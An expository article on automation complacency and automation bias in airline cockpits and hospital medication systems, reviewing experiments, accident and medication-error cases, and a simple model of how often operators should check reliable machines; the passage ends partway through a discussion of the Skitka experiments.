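# Automation complacency and the response to operator error in aviation and hospital medication systems

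## Automation in cockpits and in hospital medication systems

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, so that the person supervising it misses failures or notices them late. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked for it among ships' crews, plant operators, pilots and hospital staff. It occurs mainly with reliable machines, because people stay alert to a device that fails every hour but have little reason to keep checking one that fails once in several years.

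Airline cockpits and hospital medication systems both rely heavily on automation and keep a trained professional in charge of the result.

### What an airliner automates

The autopilot and autothrottle do most of the routine flying. The autopilot holds the heading and altitude the pilots set, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power to control speed. Pilots load or type the route into a third device, a computer called the flight management system. Together, the three can control the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The audit cites an FAA estimate that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time.

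Crews can choose how much automation to use, and the auditors distinguish four levels. In full auto-flight, the aircraft follows the programmed route. In tactical auto-flight, the autopilot stays on, but the pilots change heading, speed or altitude through a control panel. At the level labelled "manual", the autothrottle still runs and the pilot steers by the flight director, a display cue showing how to pitch and bank. Crews use this level mainly for take-off, initial departure and landing. The fourth level, fully unaided flying, is for events such as avoiding another aircraft or recovering from a stall. Much of what airlines count as manual flying is therefore partly automated. Crews have less choice above 29,000 feet, where regulators have cut the minimum vertical gap between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000 and airlines require the autopilot to hold it.

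Other systems intervene or give warnings only when something is going wrong. On some aircraft, flight envelope protection limits the effect of a pilot's inputs to keep the aircraft away from speeds and angles at which it would stall or overstress its structure. A collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and issues an instruction to climb or descend. A terrain-warning system sounds an alarm when the flight path leads towards the ground. On most airliners the pilots then fly the escape manoeuvre themselves.

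The rest of the pilots' job is largely supervision. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding advice to airlines, divides this work between two roles. The pilot flying controls the path, and counts as flying the aircraft even while the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring compares the actual path with the expected one and speaks up about deviations. Both must be able to fly the aircraft by hand, and both are always responsible for the path. In one of the FAA's examples, the pilot flying does not answer two successive challenges, and the pilot monitoring takes the controls.

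This takes judgement as well as attention. In another FAA example, a pilot expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle. In a different example from the same list, an aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path and slows, a wind-shear warning appears and the flight guidance switches to escape commands. The pilot decides not to interfere. Pilots also have to keep track of which mode, or setting, is active. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the active one.

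Airlines have not always trained pilots in monitoring. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that only 5 of 19 initial simulator training plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. It also cited a 1994 study in which the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The Board had chosen accidents that involved the flight crew, so the figure is not a share of all accidents, and it does not show whether automation contributed to the errors.

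### The path of a drug order

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient on a ward with a full set of automated medication systems. (Many hospitals have only some of them, and the sequence varies.)

Clinicians enter prescriptions through computerized order entry software, which usually includes decision support that suggests doses and warns of hazards. If a doctor picks a penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning and continue, which is called an override, a permitted bypass of an automated check. The doctor is responsible for the prescription in either case.

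The order then goes to a pharmacist, who reviews it with software that screens again for drug interactions and unusual doses. A bar-code scan may confirm that the package from the shelf holds the right drug. The pharmacist is responsible for approving the order and for what leaves the pharmacy.

On the ward, the drug may be stored in a dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled store that releases medicines to nurses. The nurse logs in and selects the patient, and the cabinet unlocks the drawer for a drug on that patient's approved list. Cabinets also have overrides that let a nurse take a drug in an emergency before the pharmacist has reviewed the order, which saves time but skips a check. In either case, the nurse is responsible for taking the right drug.

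The last check is bar-code administration. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the software compares both with the current order. A nurse can defeat this check with a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the task done, such as scanning a spare wristband at the desk. The software then records a match even though nobody has identified the patient in the bed. The nurse is responsible for giving the dose, and no colleague checks it again before it reaches the patient.

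Yusuff, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, types and severity of medication errors*, cite a 1995 study by Bates and colleagues that traced 56 percent of preventable drug harm to prescribing, 34 percent to administration, 6 percent to transcription and 4 percent to dispensing. These figures predate 2000, which Yusuff and colleagues treat as the start of automation in medication work. Prescribing and administration are the obvious places to automate because they accounted for most of the harm. Yusuff and colleagues suspect that the resulting gains may give staff a false sense of security, but their paper is the plan for a review and reports no results that could confirm this.

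### How the two settings differ

Two pilots sit side by side, look at largely the same instruments and attend to one flight, so each can often see the other's slip as it happens. A drug order passes between a doctor, a pharmacist and one or more nurses, who may never meet and who each handle many patients in a shift. A nurse who receives an odd dose may reasonably assume that someone who handled the order earlier has already questioned it.

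The settings also differ in their degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out the action. An autopilot moves the control surfaces, while most of the medication systems compare information, give warnings or unlock drugs, and a person still writes the order and gives the drug. Loss of hand skills is therefore a more direct worry in the cockpit, while hospitals have more reason to worry about staff growing tired of warnings. A nurse who distrusts a dose can usually withhold it and call the pharmacy, but a crew must keep flying the aircraft while they think.

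Evidence about errors also accumulates differently in aviation and hospitals. Investigators examine an airliner crash at length, whereas a wrong dose may harm one patient who was already ill without anyone recognizing the cause.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias, a different fault from complacency, means giving an automated cue or recommendation more weight than available contrary evidence. A complacent pilot does not look at the altimeter, while a pilot with automation bias sees that it contradicts the flight guidance and follows the guidance anyway. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, points out that researchers have typically treated the two faults separately.

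An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug despite the patient's known allergy because no warning appeared. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as accepting a dose that the software calculated from an outdated body weight.

A missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because an operator who checks an instrument as often as its failure rate justifies will still miss an occasional fault. To judge fairly whether an operator was complacent, one needs to know how often the machine fails and how often a sensible person would have checked it.

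Parasuraman and Riley placed these faults in a wider scheme in 1997. They defined *use* as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

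*Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could help, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, a case that Lee and See also mention. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is. Suppose that 10 in a hypothetical 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a warning system flags all 10 along with 5 percent of the safe ones. Doctors then see about 510 warnings, of which about 500 are false. A doctor who learns to dismiss them is right about 98 percent of the time. Making the system less sensitive would reduce the false warnings, but it would also let some dangerous prescriptions through.

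The remaining category, *abuse*, occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job consists of whatever the automation leaves over. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An investigator who applies the scheme therefore has to examine the decisions of designers and managers as well as the actions of the operator.

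### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how an operator's job becomes a by-product. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove that person from the system. Designers make errors too, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. The larger problem is that the designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator with an "arbitrary collection of tasks", regardless of whether people do them well.

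One of the operator's remaining tasks is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring can end up performing like a novice. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act in an emergency has no time for this. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, which require more skill than average, and an operator who is out of practice is likely to have less.

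The other task is to monitor the machine. Bainbridge inferred from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Engineers also install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster and from more variables than a person can handle, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

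Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds, and did not argue for a return to manual control. For other situations, she recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was unrealistic. She also recommended that automation fail obviously, because automatic control can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until the trend is beyond control. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Her five-page paper gives good reasons to expect problems, but it relies on other people's studies, presents no new data and does not estimate how large the problems would be. Some of the evidence is also mixed. Ephrath and Young, whom she cites, found that people controlled a single loop better by hand,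 but that an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator.

### The proposed cycle

These ideas suggest a cycle with four steps:

1. Designers automate a task, partly because they consider people unreliable at it.
2. The operators who now supervise the machine check it less, follow it when it is wrong and lose practice at the work.
3. An operator makes an error, and others put the failure down to the human.
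4. Designers or managers respond with re-automation, meaning that they add or extend automation in response to the error, and the process begins again.

Bainbridge supports the first half of this claim and gives reasons to expect the operator's error, but she does not say that such errors then lead to more automation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) come closer in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They describe automation as the field's "ultimate solution" for unreliable people, and trace the attitude to Paul Fitts, who proposed in 1951 to divide work by comparing what humans and machines each do better. They reject the premise because they think people fill the gaps between a design and the real conditions of work by varying what they do. However, they are describing how a discipline thinks, which does not establish what airlines and hospitals do after an error.

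The cycle could break at any point. Operators might check reliable machines about as often as their reliability warrants, or make no more errors than people who do the same work by hand. Organizations might respond to errors with training or extra staff. The FAA did something like this in 2022, when it advised airlines to identify opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Even if the whole cycle occurs, each round of automation might still prevent more harm than it causes. A less welcome possibility is that harm relocates, with one kind of error falling while another rises at a different step, for a different person or in a different form. For example, a hospital's new dispensing cabinets might end mix-ups in the pharmacy while nurses on the wards begin to take the wrong drugs from the cabinets more often by override.

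## Why operators check reliable automation less often

Pilots and accident investigators spoke of complacency for years before anyone measured it. According to a NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), Earl Wiener described complacency in 1981 as a state of mind with a "low index of suspicion". Wiener wanted research on the subject because the word appeared so often in accident analyses and in crews' reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US incident database. Experimenters then had to test whether supervising reliable automation makes people miss failures they would otherwise catch.

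### The experiments of 1989 and 1993

Thackray and Touchstone looked for automation complacency in 1989 and did not find it. Their participants did a simulated air traffic control task, some with an automated aid that advised on how to resolve potential collisions. The aid failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. Participants using it responded faster to the late failure, although they should have responded more slowly if a good record breeds complacency. The early failure may have put them on guard, in which case the experiment was poorly suited to detecting complacency at the second failure.

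In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people each complete four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation that ran on a personal computer. Participants did two tasks by hand. They continually steered a marker back to its target, a task called tracking, and they managed the fuel. They also monitored the engine instruments, where an automated routine handled most of the malfunctions and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

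Reliability in this experiment was the percentage of malfunctions that the routine handled. It stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another group. Prinzel gives the two levels as 87.5 and 56.25 percent, though the lower one is 52 percent in other accounts.

Participants caught 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes of use.

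The level of reliability mattered much less than its constancy. Prinzel reports that people who supervised the constantly poor routine did about as badly as those who supervised the constantly good one, even though the poor routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions. This weakens the simple claim that people stop checking a machine because it is good. The varying routine failed more often than the constantly good one, but the extra reminders to check cannot explain why its supervisors did better, because the constantly poor routine failed even more often and its supervisors did not benefit.

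Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency was the main influence. One reading is that people soon stop learning anything new about a machine whose reliability is steady, whether good or bad, but keep finding their impressions out of date when it changes every ten minutes. Prinzel connects this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people accept a first impression without much thought and don't revisit it when it starts to matter. Langer listed routine, repetition and very high or low workload among the conditions that encourage it, and all of them occur in a cockpit. But the experiment did not test this explanation against others.

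Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997. They suspected that people might miss failures because the monitoring display was away from the tasks they were doing by hand, so they moved it to the centre of the screen. Participants still monitored poorly when reliability stayed at 87.5 percent and did better when it alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. The second experiment therefore replicated the effect with a central display, although the same three researchers ran both.

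### Competing tasks

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel management tasks. With only monitoring to do, participants detected failures almost perfectly, whether or not the automated routine's reliability varied. The failures were evidently easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had other tasks to do.

This helps to explain why Thackray and Touchstone did not find complacency in 1989. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the reasons were that the session was short and that participants had only one monitoring task. The first reason is hard to accept, since the 1989 session lasted two hours and the effect in 1993 appeared within 20 minutes. The second fits the evidence well, including incident reports, in which complacency tends to appear when a pilot has many tasks at once.

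Complacency seems to differ from the failure of vigilance that Bainbridge described, in which an operator with too little to do stops paying attention. The participants in the 1993 study were busy, and they did worst at the one task that a machine would usually do for them. Giving extra duties to a supervisor who seems underused might therefore relieve boredom but make monitoring worse.

Molloy and Parasuraman went on to test a much rarer failure in a 1996 experiment where the automation failed only once. Only about half of the participants who were doing several tasks at once noticed it. A single failure is closer to what a pilot or nurse encounters at work, and it means no earlier failure could have put participants on guard.

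There is some support from outside the laboratory. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the MITRE Corporation, describes a study in which Jones and Endsley classified the errors of awareness in 143 incidents that crews reported between January 1986 and May 1992. Failure to monitor was the major problem, most often because another task distracted the crew. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category. Competing work is therefore clearly a hazard on real flights, but much of the poor monitoring in these reports may have had little to do with trust in automation. The reports also depend on what crews noticed and chose to disclose. Pilots can readily recall an interruption, but may not know that months of trouble-free flights have made checking the instruments seem less worthwhile.

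### Attention and the machine's record

These results fit an account in which complacency is a reallocation of attention. A person with three tasks cannot watch them all at once and has to choose, usually without thinking about it, where to look next. The marker visibly drifts when the person neglects the tracking task, but nearly always nothing happens when they neglect the automated gauges. Over time they look more at the tracking task and less at the gauges, which the automation seems to be handling. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in complacency and finds the effect in experts as well as novices.

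A simulation called AutoCAMS gives a more direct measure of what operators check than missed failures do. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it as the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which runs by itself until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then offers a diagnosis. The readings that would confirm or contradict it stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each click reveals a reading for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify, so the experimenter can compare the number of readings the operator checked with the number needed.

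In two earlier sets of experiments with this kind of task, Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had generally not looked at the readings that would have exposed it. Manzey and colleagues treat this as the same withdrawal of attention that occurs when people monitor an automated process. However, some participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments opened the contradictory reading and still did not take it in, an effect the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Records of which readings people open can therefore overstate how much they check.

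People base their expectations of a machine largely on its record. Bonnie Muir, whose work in the 1980s and 1990s shaped the study of trust in automation, described trust as an expectation that changes with experience. At first, people judge a machine by how predictably it behaves. Prinzel, citing Muir's work and later experiments by Lee and Moray, reports that trust often drops after a malfunction and then recovers if no more follow. Long periods without failure may therefore encourage poor monitoring even in people who have seen the machine fail.

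Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but good and bad experiences do not affect it equally. In a second experiment, which tracked automation bias over time, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a run of correct performance. Trust is hardest to calibrate with the most reliable machines, because a person who has never seen one fail has had little chance to learn what a failure looks like or how likely it is.

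Lee and Moray found that operators deciding whether to use automation weigh their trust in it against their confidence in doing the job by hand, and that individuals differ a good deal. Riley's experiments, which Gawron summarizes, suggest that a failure does not always change behaviour. Students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting a drifting marker, and could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right 50 or 90 percent of the time. Only 35 percent used it under normal conditions and 50 percent under high workload, and the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing. However, Riley measured whether people switched the automation on, and someone who leaves a doubtful system running may still watch it closely.

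Some researchers have looked for people who are especially prone to complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire and gave it to 139 students, then to another 175. One item is about whether people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. In 2001 Prinzel and three colleagues divided 40 students into high and low scorers and had them monitor an automated system while tracking and managing fuel. High scorers did worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had simply been moving attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should have been better. Questionnaire scores also correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice a road sign, so the questionnaire may partly measure general absent-mindedness.

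### From the simulator to the job

The 33 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a pilot or pharmacist would miss a failure. Prinzel's percentages for the 1993 experiment equal 14 and 9 malfunctions in 16. If each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, the smallest number that fits, the good routine left one to the participant about every five minutes. No airline would accept an autopilot that failed that often. Laboratory experiments need frequent failures because, at a realistic rate, an experimenter might have to wait years for each participant to encounter one.

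The direction of this bias is unclear. A professional who has not seen a failure for years is less likely to expect one than a student who saw one five minutes ago, so real detection rates might be lower. The 1996 experiment with a single failure strengthens this concern, although participants in a simulator probably still suspect that something will happen. On the other hand, professionals know their equipment, face serious consequences and often have alarms or a colleague to help them, which might raise detection rates. Multiplying the 33 percent by a real machine's failure rate to estimate total misses assumes that these differences cancel out, and there is no good reason to think they do.

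*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experience alone therefore does not seem to be enough protection, and it is risky to dismiss the laboratory results just because the participants were students. People who share their attention between tasks monitor a steady machine less well than people who have nothing else to do, and this difference is probably a better guide to real work than either percentage.

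### The dispute over the word

Some researchers do not accept that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation that experts have adopted without making it testable.

The first objection to the word "complacency" is that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. The crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit in August 1987, which killed 154 people, is an example. In Prinzel's account, the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure the wing flaps and slats were extended for take-off. A warning system that should have alerted the crew was not working. Prinzel blames the crash partly on the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation. Calling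 the missed check complacent adds information only if there is separate evidence about the crew, for instance that they had come to skip the checklist because the warning had always worked.

Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that such a model cannot be falsified. An investigator can call a crew complacent if they miss a failure and vigilant if they catch it. Neither outcome counts against the model, because the investigator infers the crew's state of mind from the outcome it is supposed to explain.

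Finally, they object that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, collects examples from safety investigations. US investigators found complacency in a police helicopter pilot who set out on a demanding night flight and ignored opportunities to land as conditions got worse. A business aviation association used the word in a report on pilots who often skipped their flight-control checks before take-off, and a military inquiry applied it to an organization's approach to parachute training. As described, none of these cases was mainly about a failure to monitor an automated system. Some of the reports use the word without defining it.

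Hollnagel and Dekker later linked their criticism of the field to a common view of people as components of a work system, a mechanical analogy they trace back at least to Newton. An investigator who holds this view will tend to treat a missed failure as a defect in the human component, for which complacency is a convenient name.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) help to explain and predict how people perform in complex systems. They rejected the criticism that these are folk concepts that nobody can falsify. They also accused their critics of factual and conceptual errors in describing the framework for designing automated systems that the three researchers had published in 2000.

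Defending the concepts of trust and workload does not automatically defend complacency, but the experiments partly do. The 1989 experiment tested a prediction about complacency and the prediction failed, so the idea is not compatible with every result. Researchers then saved the theory by changing the conditions, as a critic might object, but the revised theory made a new prediction that could also have failed. It predicted that participants would monitor poorly when they had several tasks but not when they had only one, and participants in 1993 could have behaved otherwise.

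The objection applies more strongly to accident reports. An experimenter can compare people who differ only in the automation they supervise, while an investigator usually has one crew, one outcome and no record of how often that crew used to check the automation. Even some researchers define complacency by its result. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots on a flight simulation, define automation-induced complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, a person who checked a gauge, turned to an urgent task and missed the gauge's failure ten seconds later was complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. Studies that count how often people check the automation already do this.

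### How often should an operator check?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators may be right to check a reliable machine less often. Each check takes time from other tasks, and an operator who constantly watched a machine that almost never fails would neglect them.

A small hypothetical example shows how one could calculate the right interval between checks. Suppose that one check costs an operator c, in whatever units measure the disruption to other work. The machine fails at an average rate of λ times per hour, and a failure costs d for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours. As long as failures are rare compared with checks, the total cost per hour is approximately

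c/T + λdT/2.

The first term falls as checks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives an interval of

T = √(2c/λd).

Suppose a check costs 1 unit and each hour of unnoticed failure costs 2,000. If the machine fails once every 10 hours on average, a rational operator minimizes the total cost by checking it every 6 minutes. If an improved machine is a hundred times more reliable, failing once every 1,000 hours, the best interval is 1 hour, so the operator checks a tenth as often. The operator then takes 30 minutes on average to notice a failure instead of 3, which might look like complacency to an investigator, but the total cost falls from 20 units per hour to 2.

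For the improved machine, three possible habits compare as follows:

| Time between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Expected cost of unnoticed failure per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

An operator who checks every four hours is complacent in the relevant sense, because the machine's real failure rate warrants more frequent checks. An operator who still checks every six minutes, as the old machine required, does even worse, although nobody is likely to criticize the frequent checks after an accident.

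The best interval between checks depends on the damage a failure does as well as on the machine's reliability. If an hour of unnoticed failure caused a loss of 200,000 units instead of 2,000, the best interval for the improved machine would go back to 6 minutes. Rare failures can therefore still justify frequent checks when they might bring down an aircraft or kill a patient. If a failure does its damage in seconds, even a check every few minutes would usually come too late, so the operator needs an alarm or an automatic response.

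The example also assumes that the operator knows the failure rate, which is hard to learn when failures are rare. A machine that fails once in 100 hours on average still has about a 5 percent chance of running for 300 hours without trouble. If that were the true rate, the best interval between checks would be about 19 minutes. An operator who reasonably inferred from the long record that the machine fails only once in 1,000 hours, and so checked hourly, would be checking too little and would incur 11 units per hour instead of about 6.

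Few experiments have compared how people monitor automation with a calculated optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task, using data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits the usual explanation. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing trust in the automation should have made it less efficient.

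In that model the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, whereas in the example above it changes with reliability. The judgment of an operator therefore depends on how the analyst represents the task and weighs the burden of checking against the harm of a missed failure. Analysts have to defend their benchmark before using it to find fault, though this dependence doesn't make the benchmark arbitrary. The 1993 results show that people detected fewer failures than they could have. It is harder to establish whether they also checked the gauges less often than they should have, because some of the attention they withheld from the gauges went to other assigned tasks.

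### What might keep people checking

The experiments suggest some remedies. Participants in the 1993 study caught far more failures when the machine's reliability varied. But no manufacturer could responsibly make an autopilot periodically less reliable to keep the crew alert, because the crew might miss some of the added failures. The practical question is whether an organization can improve monitoring without making the real equipment less reliable.

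Letting trainees experience failures before they start work is one way to encourage operators to check automation. In the AutoCAMS experiments by Bahner and colleagues, people who had never experienced a failure of the aid, for example during training, were more likely to rely on it without checking it properly. This is consistent with Manzey and colleagues' later finding that failures affect people more than good performance does. That finding also suggests that ordinary practice is not enough, because hours with an aid that always works teach trainees that checking is unnecessary.

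Lee and Moray's work indicates that trust recovers during a long run without malfunctions, so one bad experience in this kind of training may not affect an operator's habits years later. Repeated sessions would probably be necessary, but the training experiments used a simulated space capsule and don't show how often an airline or a hospital should hold them.

A different approach is to hand the task back to the operator at intervals. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of manual control in each shift, mainly to preserve skill. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, discuss a more flexible form called adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the job. They say it might keep the benefits of automation while limiting drawbacks such as over-reliance and poorer awareness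 of the system. Manual work would force the operator to look at the gauges again and refresh their knowledge of how the process behaves. But the operator might make mistakes that the machine would have avoided, and at each handover it may be unclear who is in control.

It is unclear whether designers can prevent complacency by changing how much the machine does. In a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, people spent more time cross-checking an aid that carried out repairs unless they vetoed them than one that only recommended repairs. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried out those actions after the operator approved them. Complacency was similar with all three.

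Building operators' confidence in their own monitoring has mixed effects. Prinzel found that confident people were less prone to complacency, but they had a narrower range of strategies for managing their workload and more often fell into other hazardous states of awareness.

Removing the competing tasks produced the clearest improvement in the 1993 experiments. Airlines do something similar by making one pilot responsible for monitoring, although that pilot usually also handles radio calls and checklists. A nurse giving drugs on a busy ward has even less protection from competing tasks, because the same person has to scan the package, check whether the dose makes sense and answer the patient in the next bed.

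## Why operators follow wrong automated advice

Checking more often helps only if people act correctly on what they find. In one Canadian hospital, a nurse compared two records of a drug order and saw that they disagreed, but gave the patient the wrong drug because the dispensing cabinet's screen listed it. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organization, took the case from a national incident-reporting system and wrote a bulletin about it, *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016).

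### The phenytoin and diltiazem error

ISMP's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016), an article from the Canadian body's US sister organization, describes what happened. An elderly patient came into hospital with new seizures. The admission orders included 300 mg of the anticonvulsant phenytoin every evening, handwritten under its brand name, Dilantin. Before the pharmacy closed, a staff member entered the order in its computer so that nurses could take the drug from the ward's cabinet overnight. This involved typing "dil" and choosing from a list that mixed brand and generic names. After an interruption, the staff member instead selected 300 mg of diltiazem, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart.

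The ward staff had copied the order correctly onto the medication administration record, the daily list of the patient's drugs, and a nurse had cosigned it. The nurse who fetched the evening dose noticed that the cabinet's screen didn't match the record, and followed the screen. The patient received one dose of long-acting diltiazem. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heart rate.

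ISMP attributes the first failure, in the pharmacy, to automation bias because the staff member accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the order entry system. A slip seems a better explanation, because the software had not recommended anything. One more letter would have distinguished the two drug names. A commentary on the bulletin, Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), treats the failure as a familiar kind of selection error and adds that the staff member was fairly new to the clinical area.

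The order itself offered little protection. It did not state what the drug was for. Patient Safety Solutions points out that a stated purpose would have given everyone a chance to object that diltiazem does not treat seizures. The dose did not look odd either, since it was 300 mg for both drugs.

The comparison at the cabinet detected the error, but the nurse then chose the wrong record. The screen looked like an independent check, but it only displayed what a person had typed in the pharmacy. ISMP observes that users tend to forget that the information depends on human input. A bar-code scan at the bedside might not have helped, because software that checked the package against the pharmacy's entry would have approved the diltiazem.

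The nurse's choice fits the definition of automation bias, but the motive is less certain. The nurse may have trusted the pharmacy more than the machine, or assumed that the doctor had changed the order since the ward staff copied it. It would also have been harder to ask with the pharmacy closed.

Patient Safety Solutions describes a near miss in which a doctor misread "U-100", the strength of an insulin product, as a dose of 100 units and ordered that amount. The pharmacy system had no dose limit for insulin. The high dose surprised the nurse, but she gave it because the wristband, package and electronic record all matched. Still uneasy, she checked the patient's earlier records, found that the usual dose was 10 units, and treated the patient in time to prevent serious harm. All three matches depended on the doctor's wrong entry, so together they were no better evidence for the dose than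 one match would have been.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Case reports cannot show how often people follow a machine against better evidence, because they usually cover only cases in which someone made an error. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured this in experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a flight simulation that 80 students performed on a personal computer. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

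Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong, whereas the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

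The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly, compared with 72 for students without it. They gave about six fewer on the 12 events it got wrong, so they finished with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 instead of 83.7. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version, reports in its abstract that people without the aid did better. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the NASA report's totals were higher for students who had it.

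These figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the aid could become before it stopped helping. It added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and cost about 0.52 per event when it was wrong. If p is the share of events that it gets wrong, half of them missed and half of them false, the gain and loss are equal when

0.13(1 − p) = 0.52p,

or when p is about 20 percent. This assumes that people would not become more careful as the aid got worse. It also counts every error equally. If an error on one of the aid's failures did twice as much damage as an ordinary error, the aid would have done more harm than good even in this experiment, where it was wrong on only 12 percent of events.

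A second experiment tested whether a partner would catch what one person missed. Skitka had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs, all with the aid. They averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each type, and the pairs did no better than the individuals.

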